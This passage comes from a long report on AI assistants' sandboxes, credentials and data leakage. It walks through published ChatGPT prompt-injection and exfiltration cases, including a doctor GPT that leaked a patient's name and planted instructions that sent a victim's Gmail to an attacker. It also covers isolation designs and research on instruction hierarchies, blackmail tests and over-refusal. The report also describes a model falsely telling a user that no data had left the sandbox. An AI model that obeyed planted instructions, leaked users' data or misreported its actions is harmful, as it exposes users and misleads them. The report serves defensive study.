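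## Protecting credentials, other people's files and data leaving the sandbox

Most of a sandbox's contents could be made public without hurting anyone. Even with Meta's internal documents in the Muse export, the main harm was that the company lost some commercial secrecy. The serious harm comes from leaked credentials, exposure of other people's files, and data that leaves the sandbox without its owner's agreement.

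Anyone who obtains a leaked credential can act with it, and the damage depends on what it gives access to and how long it keeps working. A stolen key to an exchange-rate service may cost its owner a few dollars, while a key to a customer database exposes everyone in the database. The owner can usually cancel a key and issue another, provided that somebody notices the leak. A leaked medical record can't be cancelled or replaced, and the patient may never learn of the leak. When data leaves the sandbox, the victim is often the user, who may only have asked an ordinary question.

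Researchers have found and demonstrated three flaws in ChatGPT, one each involving credentials, other people's files and data leaving the sandbox. OpenAI has since fixed all three, and none of the published reports describes a real victim.

### Reference files in custom GPTs

The reference files that people attach to a custom GPT might include a tutor's worked solutions or a consultant's private price list. The security researcher Johann Rehberger described a flaw in how ChatGPT stored these files in *ChatGPT*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red. As soon as a GPT ran code, ChatGPT copied that GPT's reference files into the user's sandbox. Ordinary ChatGPT and every GPT the user opened shared this one sandbox, so any of these GPTs could read or overwrite the others' files.

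This put both users and GPT creators at risk. A user who uploaded a spreadsheet of personal finances to ChatGPT, and later tried a stranger's GPT, gave that GPT full access to the spreadsheet. A malicious GPT could also read another creator's reference files if someone had used that creator's GPT first. Rehberger concluded that OpenAI couldn't guarantee the security of files in a private GPT. Each user's sandbox stayed separate from other users' sandboxes, so a malicious creator could reach only people who opened the malicious GPT.

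The single sandbox existed before custom GPTs. In May 2023, files left over from earlier conversations were fairly harmless, because only the user who had put them there could see them. The design became a security problem once OpenAI let strangers write instructions for GPTs that ran in that sandbox.

Rehberger reported the flaw in November 2023, and OpenAI confirmed that it was a security problem. He got no answer when he asked about progress, so he published after more than 90 days. Before fixing the flaw in May 2024, OpenAI switched Code Interpreter off by default for new GPTs, which presumably reduced the number of people affected. OpenAI's bug bounty rules exclude running code in one's own sandbox, and Rehberger's demonstration needed little more than that, but his code could reach another party's files.

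Separating the GPTs didn't hide a GPT's reference files from its users. Six months after the fix, Willison still considered these files the one real worry in Figueroa's findings. Embrace The Red advises creators to disable Code Interpreter in any GPT with private files. This helps, but a model that answers questions from a document can also quote it, so a creator who must keep a document private shouldn't attach it.

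### A patient's name and diagnosis

OpenAI says the sandbox where ChatGPT analyses data cannot make direct outbound network requests. If a custom GPT has a legitimate reason to send something to an outside service, ChatGPT shows the user the data and the destination and asks for approval. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) describes a way around both protections. The security company found that OpenAI had blocked the usual routes out of the container but left a less obvious one open.

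A single malicious prompt could then leak data to an attacker with every new message, such as the user's own words, text from an uploaded file or the model's conclusions. Users might paste in such a prompt because many websites offer ready-made prompts that promise better results or free premium features. The creator of a custom GPT could also build in a malicious prompt.

Check Point Research built a demonstration GPT that acted as a personal doctor. The user uploaded a PDF of laboratory results that included the patient's name, described some symptoms and asked for help interpreting the results. The GPT gave a medical assessment, but it also sent the assessment and the patient's name to the researchers' server without any warning or request for approval. An attacker wouldn't need the whole PDF, since the model had already extracted the most valuable parts.

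When the user asked whether the data had been sent anywhere, ChatGPT confidently answered that it hadn't, and said the file was only in a secure internal location. Check Point Research attributes the model's behaviour to a false assumption that its environment couldn't send data out, so it didn't recognise the transfer as one it should resist or ask about. The denial was therefore probably a mistake and not a lie, but the model had no way to support it. It could truthfully have said, "I haven't knowingly sent the file anywhere, but I can't see all the network traffic from this container."

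If the instructions for a model with a sandbox include only "Data can't leave this container," the model has little reason to be suspicious of code that does something odd with a patient's name. That statement describes the network, and it becomes false as soon as somebody finds a gap. An instruction such as "Don't send the user's data anywhere without asking" still applies after that.

The researchers also used the gap to run their own commands in the container. The results went straight to their server and never appeared in the conversation, so the model had no chance to refuse the commands.

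OpenAI told Check Point that it had already identified the underlying problem itself. It finished deploying the fix on 20 February 2026, more than five weeks before Check Point published its findings. The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) reports a later leak of chat data through ChatGPT's web page previews. OpenAI has patched that leak too.

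### A credential that opened too much

ChatGPT's containers can't reach the internet, so OpenAI ran an internal service that supplied the software packages they needed to install, and gave them credentials for it. *ChatGPT Flaw Could Let Attackers Steal Gmail Data Across User Accounts* (Divya, 2026) reports Check Point's finding that these credentials also gave access to some of the service's management functions, which an ordinary container didn't need. Containers from different accounts shared the service, so they could exchange data through it even though OpenAI had tried to isolate them from each other. TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* quotes Check Point's confirmation that one account's container could read what another account's container had written moments earlier.

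In the demonstration, the victim had connected a Gmail account to ChatGPT and then asked an unrelated question. Instructions planted by the attacker caused ChatGPT to answer the question normally and, in the same turn, fetch emails and pass them to the attacker's ChatGPT session. Divya reports that the only visible sign was a "Talked to Gmail" label, which appeared after ChatGPT had read the mail. The attacker could also have stolen data from Google Drive, Microsoft Teams or GitHub if the victim had connected them.

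eSecurity Planet's *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Secretly Hijack a Victim's AI Session* (2026) points out that the attack needed neither a stolen password nor a server of the attacker's own. OpenAI confirmed that it had shut down the internal service. eSecurity Planet gives no date for this, but notes that the channel no longer worked by the time Check Point completed its report, which the press covered on 9 September 2026.

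The credential would not have looked very important, because anyone who found it in a list of settings could reasonably have taken it for a password to a store of mostly public software. The proxy password that Willison hid in his notes served the same purpose, though it may not have been the same credential. Even when a credential is known to work, a model can't determine how much it gives access to, and often the people who issued it don't know either.

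Hiding the password would not have protected the Gmail user, because the attack used it inside the container and did not depend on anyone seeing it. OpenAI could have prevented the leak by limiting the credential to downloads or by giving each account a separate space on the service.

### How Meta separates Muse from its secrets

The most reliable way to stop a model from revealing information is to deny it access to that information. Sheasha writes that Meta designed Muse on the assumption that the agent may be under attack, and compares the result to "two isolated security domains on one box". The box is the user's virtual machine, with one domain for the agent and another for what the agent shouldn't control.

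Meta calls the agent's part the runtime cell. It is a container inside the virtual machine and holds the harness, the user's workspace and the tools that Muse runs. Its root filesystem is separate from that of the surrounding machine, where the user's more sensitive data is stored. The Linux administrator's account, also called "root", can normally do anything on a computer. In Muse, root inside the cell corresponds to an account with no special privileges outside it, so an attacker who takes over the whole cell doesn't automatically control the rest of the machine.

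Meta also limits which kernel functions programs in the cell can call, which leaves an attacker fewer ways to break out. But the cell and the protected services still share a kernel, so a serious flaw in the functions still allowed could expose both.

Anthropic's hosted agent service now runs the harness outside the sandbox, but Meta's Muse keeps it in the cell with files and web pages that may contain an attacker's instructions. Malicious code in the cell may therefore be able to tamper with the harness, which makes it more important that the safety services run elsewhere. One of these services uses separate models and classifiers to check the main model's inputs and outputs for prompt injection and other threats.

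Credentials for connected services also stay outside the cell. Sheasha claims that the agent doesn't see the real ones. If so, an attacker who tricks Muse into printing everything it can read still won't get the password to the user's mailbox. This doesn't protect the emails themselves, which Muse has to read to be useful.

All of Muse's interactions with the outside world go through a checkpoint that Meta calls the Sentinel, which the agent can't override. If a malicious web page got Muse to try to send someone the user's tax return, the Sentinel could still block it. In ChatGPT's March case, by contrast, the data left by a route that nobody was checking.

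A checkpoint also needs a way to distinguish bad transfers from good ones. If the Sentinel covers everything Sheasha claims, James's archive passed through it on the way to his storage account, with the SSH key files inside. That is consistent with Meta's policy, since James was the user and the storage was his. But it suggests that, at least in September, the Sentinel didn't stop files just because they looked like keys. It is unclear whether the Sentinel examined the archive at all.

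Meta doesn't present the design as complete. Sheasha expects Muse to keep making mistakes, though fewer and less damaging ones, and Meta's bug bounty offers up to $130,000 for a successful prompt injection that affects a single user. Koebler's report that Meta's engineers found flaws just before launch supports this caution. Those flaws were in the isolation around the virtual machine, so no arrangement of services inside it would have compensated for them.

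### How OpenAI's dots sign in

OpenAI launched its own always-on agents, called dots, three weeks after Muse. Their design broadly resembles Meta's. Each dot has its own computer, and OpenAI advertises a protected workspace, secure sign-ins and a separate check before a dot acts. OpenAI's *Introducing dots* also lists access permissions and action review among the user's controls.

Since 2 December 2026, a ChatGPT dot has been able to sign in to some websites with the user's saved logins. Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026) describes the feature and quotes OpenAI's help pages, but Xcelcor didn't test it on an account. A user of the password manager 1Password chooses the login, checks the website's address and approves the sign-in, and OpenAI promises that "Your password isn't shown to the AI model." Users can also type a password into a form that passes it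 directly to the dot's browser. Neither method protects a password that the user pastes into the chat or leaves in a document.

Once the dot signs in to a website, it stays signed in until the website ends the session, so one approval can cover many later visits. A model that never sees the password can't repeat it to an attacker, who might use it for months or try it on other sites. But an attacker who can direct a signed-in dot may not need the password. Check Point's researchers read the victim's Gmail without one.

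OpenAI addresses this partly by limiting what a dot can do alone. The user has to take over to change a password or transfer money, and OpenAI designed dots to ask before making a payment or a booking. These limits are sensible, but they all apply to actions that change something, and the attack on Gmail only read emails and passed them on. Xcelcor also recommends keeping on a setting that makes the dot ask before it opens each new website. That helps against unfamiliar sites but doesn't protect a mailbox that the user has already approved.

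Meta emphasises a checkpoint that works whatever the agent or the user is doing. Dots rely more on the user, who, according to their help pages, approves logins, decides which sites the dot may open and can review its work in an activity log. Users can judge their own affairs better than any automated check can, but they get tired of approving things. A log helps users find out what went wrong, but by then the data may already have leaked, as it had when ChatGPT displayed "Talked to Gmail". OpenAI acknowledges that its defences against malicious instructions reduce the risk but "do not eliminate it".

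Both accounts come from the companies that sell the products, and a design can seem sound but still contain a mistake. Endor Labs' *CVE-2026-136998* describes such a mistake in Docker Sandboxes, a product for running agents in isolation. An agent add-on that a developer had approved once could send the developer's real Anthropic, OpenAI or GitHub key to an attacker. Docker fixed this in version 0.55.0.

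### The SSH keys in the Muse export

An archive from the agent's own computer contained SSH key files, which at first sight seems to conflict with Sheasha's claim that the agent doesn't see real credentials. James didn't establish what the keys gave access to. He was right not to try them, since logging in to somebody else's server with a key found by chance could be illegal. Meta doesn't appear to have explained the keys beyond its general assurance about exports.

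"SSH key files" can mean several things. Some are public keys, which people share freely because they can't be used to log in. Others are host keys, which many Linux systems create automatically so that a computer can prove its identity to people who connect to it. A stolen host key might let an attacker impersonate that machine, but it doesn't give access to any others. Muse could also have made a key for James to use, for example to connect to a site where he stores code. That key would be sensitive, but it would belong to James.

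The worrying possibility is that Meta forgot to remove a private key it had used to build or maintain these machines. If the key still worked and every user's machine had a copy, anyone with a Muse account might have been able to get into systems that weren't theirs, and the claim about credentials would be false in the most important case.

The harmless explanations are more common on ordinary Linux machines, so it would be wrong to call the export a proven leak of credentials. But that is only a guess from how Linux usually works. The claim could also be true in a narrower sense, because Sheasha mainly discusses credentials for services that users connect, such as email, and a host key isn't one of those.

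It's also unclear which part of the machine James copied. If Meta's isolation worked, his "root filesystem" was the one inside the runtime cell, and he couldn't reach the protected services. James found Ubuntu software, while Sheasha describes the cell's system as Debian, on which Ubuntu is based. The difference may just be imprecise wording. Meta could settle the matter by stating what kind of keys they were, whether each machine had its own, and whether any of them worked elsewhere.

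### What a refusal is worth

Many engineers think a company should assume that users can read everything in a sandbox, and should not rely on the model's refusals for security. The commenter who claimed to have helped build Code Interpreter took this position in 2023, and Muse's inconsistent refusals support it.

The opposing view is that a refusal can still help when another protection fails. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, treats model alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches what its makers intend) and sandboxing as separate layers of defence. Isolation failed in all three ChatGPT cases, and companies do leave secrets behind. When that happens, the model may be the last safeguard against a leak.

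The cases give each side some support:

| Case | What a more careful model could have done | What ended the exposure |
|---|---|---|
| GPTs sharing a sandbox | Very little, since the other files looked like the user's own | OpenAI separated the GPTs |
| The personal doctor GPT | Refuse to run the code that sent the data, but not the commands the attacker ran directly | OpenAI closed the route |
| Gmail data passed between accounts | Ignore the planted instructions, or ask before opening the mailbox | OpenAI shut down the internal service |
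| SSH keys in the Muse export | Point out the key files and offer to leave them out | Unknown, and there may have been no exposure |

In each ChatGPT case, a technical change ended the exposure. The model had a chance to stop both of the leaks that Check Point demonstrated, and it stopped neither. This is strong evidence against relying on refusals alone, but weaker evidence that refusals are useless, because researchers usually publish only the attacks that work.

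Both Check Point attacks also show why a model shouldn't follow an instruction just because its source has authority in the conversation. A malicious prompt that the user pastes in arrives as the user's own message. The creator of a custom GPT has a role much like a developer's, and developers outrank users under OpenAI's chain of command. The model therefore has to treat the instruction itself as suspicious because it harms the user and is hidden from them.

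Much of the disagreement stems from how many attempts an attacker gets. Suppose a model refuses a harmful request 95 times out of 100, and each attempt is independent. A user who can try 50 times in their own sandbox has about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.95⁵⁰), so the refusals are mostly an inconvenience. An attacker who plants an instruction in a shared conversation may get only one attempt at each victim. If 1,000 people open the conversation, the same model protects about 950 of them.

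The real number would probably be lower, because attempts aren't independent. An attacker can open an ordinary account, test different wordings against the same model and plant only the one that works best. This still takes some effort, and a provider that spots the attack may be able to respond before it reaches many people. A refusal can therefore be useful, but no company should rely on it to protect a secret.

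Companies should therefore follow the first view when deciding what to put in a sandbox, but the second is better guidance for the model. A provider should expect the model to reveal whatever it can read, and the model should consider that the provider may have left something sensitive in the sandbox. The model should therefore refuse instructions that a stranger has planted, question unexplained data transfers and avoid printing passwords. It can still list Python packages, because the list wouldn't be dangerous even if the sandbox's isolation failed.

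Creators of custom GPTs depend on refusals more than most people, because the model has to read their reference files to answer questions. If they instruct the model not to hand over copies, it will refuse many casual requests. That may be enough for a tutor's worked solutions, where an occasional leak does little damage, but it is far from enough for patients' records.

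## Training the behaviour

An assistant's answer to "show me the files" depends partly on the instructions in its context and partly on the tendencies it acquired in training. OpenAI and Anthropic have published several ways of shaping both, but neither they nor Meta appear to have published any training aimed at requests to inspect the execution environment. Most of the evidence therefore comes from similar problems, such as keeping a system prompt private or ignoring instructions hidden in a web page.

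### Instructions in the system prompt

The quickest method is to edit the system prompt, which requires no training. A provider that wants to let users look around the sandbox can add a sentence saying so, which takes effect in the next conversation. If the policy changes, the provider can change the sentence the same day. But the sentence only works in products that include it. If a developer builds a shopping assistant on the same model without that sentence, the model falls back on its training.

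A model may also read an instruction and fail to follow it. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) tested this at OpenAI with GPT-3.5 Turbo. They wrote a system message that ranked the sources of instructions and told the model not to reveal the message or any passwords or keys in it. They compared this with training the model on examples of the same ranking. The trained model resisted attacks much better, and in some tests combining the training with the system message worked best.

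That message told the model what to withhold, whereas ChatGPT and Muse refused requests that their companies allowed. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on such refusals. In some of its tests, the higher-ranked instruction gave the model a password and said it was not confidential. An attacking model then reworded a harmless request to make it look forbidden. Before extra training, GPT-5-Mini scored 0.79 out of 1 on these tests, so it failed about a fifth of the time on requests it had permission to meet. Ordinary users don't try to make their requests look forbidden, so they would probably see fewer failures. Still, one sentence of permission in Muse's system prompt might not have stopped every refusal. Nobody seems to have published a test of such a sentence for sandbox files.

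### Training on a written specification

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (December 2024) introduced a method that teaches a model the text of the company's safety rules. Earlier methods used the rules only to decide which answers were good, so the model had to infer the rules from those judgments. The paper argues that inferring them takes a lot of data and leaves the boundaries unclear.

OpenAI starts with a reasoning model trained to be helpful, without any safety data. For each training conversation, it puts the relevant rules into the system prompt and has a model write its reasoning and a reply. A separate reward model, which can also read the rules, filters out the poor results. OpenAI then deletes the rules from the prompt and uses supervised fine-tuning to train the model to reproduce the reasoning and reply without them. In the reinforcement learning that follows, the model writes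 new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

OpenAI measured how well its o1 model resisted jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, and how often it refused harmless questions. o1 did better on the two measures combined than GPT-4o and the other models OpenAI tested. The safety rules concerned harmful content such as help with crimes, and the published results don't cover requests about the sandbox.

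OpenAI's training of GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 for programming, is a little closer to the subject. According to *Addendum to GPT-5 system card* (2025), OpenAI wrote a detailed policy on malware and generated training prompts, pieces of code and environment configurations based on it. The configurations were the setting for requests to write malware, and users weren't asking to inspect them. OpenAI also tried to avoid making the model too cautious, because legitimate work on an operating system kernel can look a lot like malware. GPT-5-Codex refused every request in a test set written by OpenAI's policy experts, but the published score doesn't show how often it refused legitimate work.

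By March 2026, OpenAI was describing deliberative alignment as helpful but incomplete. One reason it gave was that a model can produce the right answers in training for the wrong reasons and then behave differently in a new situation. When OpenAI updated the Model Spec in October, it said it was exploring new training methods to help models internalise its principles, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Reuters. The report doesn't describe the methods.

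### Training on the order of authority

OpenAI's ranking of instructions goes back at least to Wallace and colleagues, who argued that models were easy to attack because they gave a stranger's web page the same priority as a developer's system message. They created two kinds of training data. When instructions were compatible, they split a request such as "write a 20 line poem in spanish" into parts, placed the parts at different levels of the ranking, and trained the model to answer as if it had received the whole request at once. When instructions conflicted, they mostly trained the model to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked one.

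Wallace and colleagues trained the model to refuse when a user asked it to repeat its system message or reveal a key in it, but to answer basic questions such as whether it had a browser tool. These examples are probably the closest published match to a request about the environment. After training, the model's resistance to system message extraction improved by 63%. It also became better at protecting passwords, although the training data had no examples of people trying to extract them.

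The method can teach a model to refuse dishonestly, because the researchers created the refusals by prompting a model to act as if it couldn't see the system message. In one example, a user asks what is in the first message of the chat, and the model learns to reply, "This is the first message of the chat." That is false, because the system message came first. OpenAI's current rules forbid a model to imply that it has no hidden instructions when it does. OpenAI hasn't said publicly whether it has since removed such examples from its training data. Using the same technique to protect files could teach a model to say that a full folder is empty.

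Later work relied more on reinforcement learning. *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025), by Zishuo Zheng and colleagues, trains models to reason about how the system prompt and the user's message relate before they answer. The training set includes both pairs that agree and pairs that conflict. The researchers used an existing set of instructions whose results a program can check, and had a language model rewrite the user's part to create the conflicts.

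Guo and colleagues define the ranking precisely. Let B₀ be the set of all possible replies, and let Cᵢ be the set of replies that satisfy the instructions from role i, starting with the system message and continuing through the developer, the user and the tools. At each step:

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if the two sets have any replies in common, and otherwise Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁.

Suppose the system message forbids printing passwords, and the user asks which version of Python is running. The model can follow both instructions, so it must give the version. If the user instead asks for every environment variable with its value, and one value is a password, the model can't follow both. Under the definition, it then doesn't have to follow any part of the user's instruction. A flat refusal counts as correct, and so does a list with the password hidden, though the list is far more useful to someone debugging.

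Each training task has a higher-ranked instruction, a slot for a conflicting message, and a short Python program that checks the reply. An attacking model writes the conflicting message, testing several versions on the model being trained and keeping the one most likely to succeed. The model being trained earns a reward when its reply passes the check. A program scores replies more consistently than a language model acting as judge and is harder to exploit, but it requires tasks with clear answers, so Guo and colleagues left out ambiguous ones. The tasks include hiding a PIN, keeping the system message private, and replying in a fixed format. None of the listed tasks involves a file, a folder or an environment variable.

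The trained version of GPT-5-Mini followed the ranking 94.1% of the time on average across 16 tests, up from 84.1% before training. OpenAI also paid 127 people to attack both models, with a bounty for success. They succeeded on 36.2% of tasks against the original model and 11.7% against the trained one, despite making more attempts against the trained one. The score on conflicts between the system message and the developer stayed at 0.86. Such conflicts could easily arise in a sandbox that OpenAI runs and a developer fills with files.

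Developers have applied this kind of training to one problem in the execution environment, prompt injection, in which attackers plant instructions in material the model reads. OpenAI trained GPT-5-Codex to ignore such instructions while coding, and it ignored 98% of them in OpenAI's tests, the same as the previous model. Sheasha writes that Meta trained Muse to be aware of prompt injection, but Meta doesn't appear to have published the data or the results. Both efforts concern instructions from outsiders, so a model could become very good at spotting these without learning how to respond when its own user asks for a copy of the disk.

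### Training from a constitution

*Claude's Constitution* describes the two phases of Constitutional AI, Anthropic's original method. First, a model criticised and revised its own answers using a list of principles. The second phase was reinforcement learning, which used another model's judgements, based on the same principles, instead of human ratings.

Anthropic's more recent training also teaches the model why it should behave in a certain way. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) reports tests in which a Claude model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime to reach its goal. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting similar temptations reduced the rate of misconduct only from 22% to 15%. When the example answers also explained the ethical reasons for the choice, the rate fell to about 3%.

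In a very different set of examples, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave advice in line with the constitution. Three million tokens of these examples worked as well as about 85 million tokens of the examples that resembled the test. Anthropic also trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well, which cut the rate of blackmail in one test from 65% to 19%. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning.

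None of this measured how Claude handles a request to see its files, and resisting blackmail is very different from deciding whether a shop would mind a customer seeing a server's name, but one finding is still relevant. When Anthropic trained the Claude 4 models, nearly all its data on avoiding harm came from conversations without tools, and Kutasov and colleagues think this gap largely explains the misconduct. Adding descriptions of tools to the training conversations helped, even though the model never needed to use them. A model that has learned in conversation to keep a system prompt private may therefore not apply the same discretion when it opens a file through a shell. This is a guess, but it would be fairly easy to test.

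Anthropic can also give Claude separate guidelines on specific subjects, and *Claude's Constitution* mentions tool integrations as one. Such guidelines could cover sandbox files, but Anthropic doesn't appear to have published any that do.

Training data for a single narrow value is easy to make. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) describes doing this for 66 values, including "non-condescending engagement". For each value, a language model generates prompts and suitable replies from a short specification. The researchers filter these down to 5,000 examples and use them to fine-tune small open models. A company could write a similar specification for requests about the environment, but deciding what to put in it is the hard part.

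### How training against leaks produces refusals

A model can protect a secret by refusing every request. If every training example that mentions a password rewards refusal, the model can earn the full reward by refusing whenever it sees the word "password", without considering who is asking or whether the password is secret. Guo and colleagues call this a shortcut. A model that learned it would also refuse to help a user who asks why a program rejects their own password.

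Wallace and colleagues saw an early form of this problem. Their trained model followed most harmless instructions nearly as well as the original, but it got worse at answering harmless questions about its system message, even though they had trained it on examples of such questions with helpful answers. They described the test as deliberately difficult and expected little effect on ordinary use, but users trying to find out what a sandbox can do ask very similar questions.

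The usual remedy is to train on harmless requests that closely resemble the harmful ones, so that the model is no longer rewarded for refusing anything that looks harmful. Guo and colleagues did this with the permitted passwords described above, and measured what happened without them. Higher is better in every column.

| Training tasks | Follows the ranking | Avoids over-refusal | Safety | Helpfulness |
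|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four groups | 0.941 | 0.950 | 0.957 | 0.773 |
| Without the permitted requests | 0.957 | 0.831 | 0.974 | 0.613 |
| Without the permitted requests or the single-rule tasks | 0.924 | 0.899 | 0.957 | 0.751 |

Without the permitted requests, the model was slightly safer but far less helpful. A company that measured only leaks would have preferred this version. The last row suggests that many of the refusals came from the single-rule tasks, several of which tell the model to protect a password or PIN. Removing these tasks as well restored most of the helpfulness.

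The trained model scored a perfect 1.00 on permitted requests like those in its training, but on a separate set, built from a game about guarding passwords, it scored 0.91 before training and 0.90 after. So the harmless examples seem to have kept the model from becoming more suspicious without making it more willing to help in general. The trained model also did slightly worse on two measures of how much people like its answers.

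If tool results in the training data usually contain attacks, a model could similarly learn to distrust all tool results, including an ordinary directory listing. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) addresses this by putting harmless tool results into 70% of the examples in which the tool result isn't the source of the conflict.

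No published training set appears to pair harmless requests about an execution environment with harmful ones. Some pairs would be easy to write, such as a request for the names of the environment variables and a request for all their values. For others, whether a request is harmful would depend on who owns the computer.

### When the policy changes and the model doesn't

The methods above work best when the right answer stays the same. For sandbox files, the right answer often depends on company policy, which can change quickly. If Meta had trained Muse to withhold its files before announcing that users could export them, Muse would have kept withholding them until Meta retrained or replaced it.

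Even the general rules change faster than the models. OpenAI tries to write the Model Spec to describe the behaviour it expects zero to three months ahead, and acknowledges that training may lag behind updates. *SpecEval* (2025) also notes that providers update their specifications regularly. Deliberative alignment could make this lag more of a problem, because the model learns the content of the rules current during its training and may keep reasoning from them after OpenAI changes them.

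How long a behaviour lasts depends on how the model learned it. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) cites research in which further fine-tuning quickly erased behaviour that earlier fine-tuning had taught, while behaviour learned in pretraining (the first stage, in which a model learns from a huge collection of text) was much more robust. Anthropic's training on documents, which resembles pretraining, also had lasting effects. Both outcomes are a problem for a policy on files, because a company might struggle to remove a rule that its model learned from documents, and might lose one taught by fine-tuning the next time it trains the model to do something else.

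A trained behaviour also carries over to every product built on the model. Training the model to always show files would suit ChatGPT's temporary sandbox but harm a shop's AI assistant.

OpenAI's work on the ranking of instructions suggests a partial solution. A company can train the model to follow whoever has the authority to set the policy, and put the policy itself in the system prompt. Guo and colleagues found some support for this. When they put a written safety policy in the system message, the trained model gave unsafe replies 0.7% of the time, compared with 6.6% for the original model. The training used simple tasks about formats, words and secrets, so the model had learned to follow rules that weren't part of its training. If the same holds for a policy on files, a company could reverse that policy by editing one paragraph of the system prompt.

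This doesn't help when the prompt doesn't mention files, which is probably the usual case. The model then has to rely on a default from its training, and a default that suits most products will be wrong for some.

### Examples with obvious answers

Models, like people, often learn a rule from its examples, so Mowshowitz's complaint about the obvious answers in the October 2026 Model Spec matters for training. If several considerations all support the same reply, the example doesn't show which should take priority when they conflict. He made much the same complaint about an earlier edition in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, where he called many of the examples "most convenient world" cases.

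OpenAI's standard for examples is close to his. It wants them to raise difficult conflicts and take a clear position on how to resolve them, usually with a hard prompt near an important boundary. It also wants to avoid needless complexity. These aims can conflict, because the details that make a case hard are often the ones an editor would remove for clarity.

A reasonable reply to Mowshowitz is that OpenAI writes the Spec mainly for people, deliberately includes few examples, and uses larger sets of tests to cover unusual situations. The model therefore learns from more than the Spec's examples, and its training data could include much harder ones.

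But a person or a model has to decide the right answers to those harder examples. In deliberative alignment, one model writes answers using the rules, and another scores them against the same rules. If the rules don't settle whether a customer may see the name of a test server, the first model has to guess, and the second has no good basis for correcting it. Training would then reinforce the guess. Python checks don't solve this either, because a program can check whether a reply contains a certain password but not whether a shop would object to what the reply reveals. So the criticism applies strongly to requests about the environment, because the easy cases hardly need training and the published rules don't settle the hard ones.

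### Fixed rules and trained judgment

Askell and Carlsmith fairly describe the drawbacks of Anthropic's preference for judgment over rules. Rules are more predictable, make violations easier to spot, and are harder for a manipulative user to argue away. But they fail in situations their authors didn't foresee. Anthropic thinks rules make most sense when mistakes have severe consequences, when the model's judgment may not be reliable enough, or when the lack of a firm commitment would give people a reason to keep pushing.

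By that standard, a fixed rule suits working credentials that belong to somebody else, because a leak can do serious damage, a stranger may try many arguments to get them, and the assistant hardly ever has a good reason to print them. An unlabelled configuration file calls for judgment, because the right response depends on the product, the file's contents and what the user needs. Package lists need little in the way of rules or judgment.

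Anthropic also objects to narrow rules because a model may draw broad conclusions from them about what kind of assistant it is. Askell and Carlsmith give the example of training Claude always to recommend professional help when a conversation turns emotional, even when this doesn't serve the person. Claude might learn that it cares more about protecting itself than about helping. A rule never to discuss the sandbox could plausibly have a similar effect, making a model evasive about its tools, its mistakes and what it did with a user's files, though nobody appears to have tested this.

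OpenAI argues for more explicit rules, partly because specific guidance reduces the variation between responses to similar requests. Muse's opposite answers in the same week show why that matters. More intelligence alone wouldn't have fixed them, because a model can't deduce what Meta has decided about its own files. OpenAI also accepts that rules won't be enough as models work more independently, and that trust will increasingly depend on dispositions such as expressing uncertainty well and avoiding bad surprises.

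The published experiments don't show how best to balance explaining reasons with practice on simple, checkable rules. Anthropic's results favour explaining reasons, but they come from tests of serious misconduct in which the right choice was clear. OpenAI's results show that practice on such rules can improve behaviour in more complicated conversations, but the researchers didn't compare this with teaching the reasons. No company has published a fair comparison, which would involve training the same model both ways and testing both versions on the same requests about an execution environment, including some where the company had just changed its policy.

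## Testing the behaviour

A test has to record separately what the model says it will do, which commands it runs, and what reaches the user or anyone else, because an assistant can refuse to reveal a secret after already exposing it. For example, if a tester hides a password in a sandbox's settings file and asks the assistant to print the file, the assistant may open it before politely refusing. The password is then in the provider's logs, and a product that shows raw command output may have displayed it just above the refusal.

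A model's replies and its tool calls often differ. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) reports an experiment on seven models with downloadable weights. In 33.6% of the cases where a model made a harmful tool call, it also wrote a refusal. A tester who read only the replies would have counted all of these cases as safe.

A tool call doesn't prove that anyone received the data. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) captured agents' tool calls before they ran, so it measured what each agent was about to send. It reports that the contents of the calls were readable in only 109 of 120 responses, and in just 14 of 24 from Claude Haiku 4.5. Counting the unreadable responses as safe would have made Haiku look much safer than the evidence supported.

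Test results also depend on when the tester looks. *It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients* (2026), a study of agents that operate phones, found that agents refused more often over a whole task than at its first step. But a tester who watches only the actions can't tell whether an agent stopped because it recognised the harm or because it got stuck. *TACT-Bench* (2026) therefore counts only explicit refusals as refusals, and puts confusion, silent non-compliance and technical failures in other categories.

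Secrets can also leak through a program's output. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) attributes 73.5% of the security issues it found to debug logging, which can leak secrets because agent frameworks feed a program's printed output into the model's context. A tester should therefore search both the command output and the reply for the planted password.

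### CIRCLE: requests that exhaust the sandbox

*Running in CIRCLE?* (Chua, 2025) tested seven OpenAI and Google models that could run code on their providers' machines. The 1,260 prompts target processor time, memory and disk space. Sixty are direct requests for heavy work, such as repeating a calculation for a minute or two. The other 1,200 combine 60 tasks with 20 introductions that give an ordinary reason for the work, such as tuning a team's test servers.

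Chua ran each prompt and had GPT-4.1 sort the result into one of six categories, based on the reply, the code and the code's output. A model could refuse, reframe the task as something safer, or ask a follow-up question. If it wrote code, the code could be incorrect (including code too simple for the task), fulfil the request, or run out of time.

| Result | o4-mini | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 Mini | GPT-4.1 Nano | Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
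|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 7.1% | 0.5% | 1.6% | 1.0% | 4.8% | 4.0% | 1.6% |
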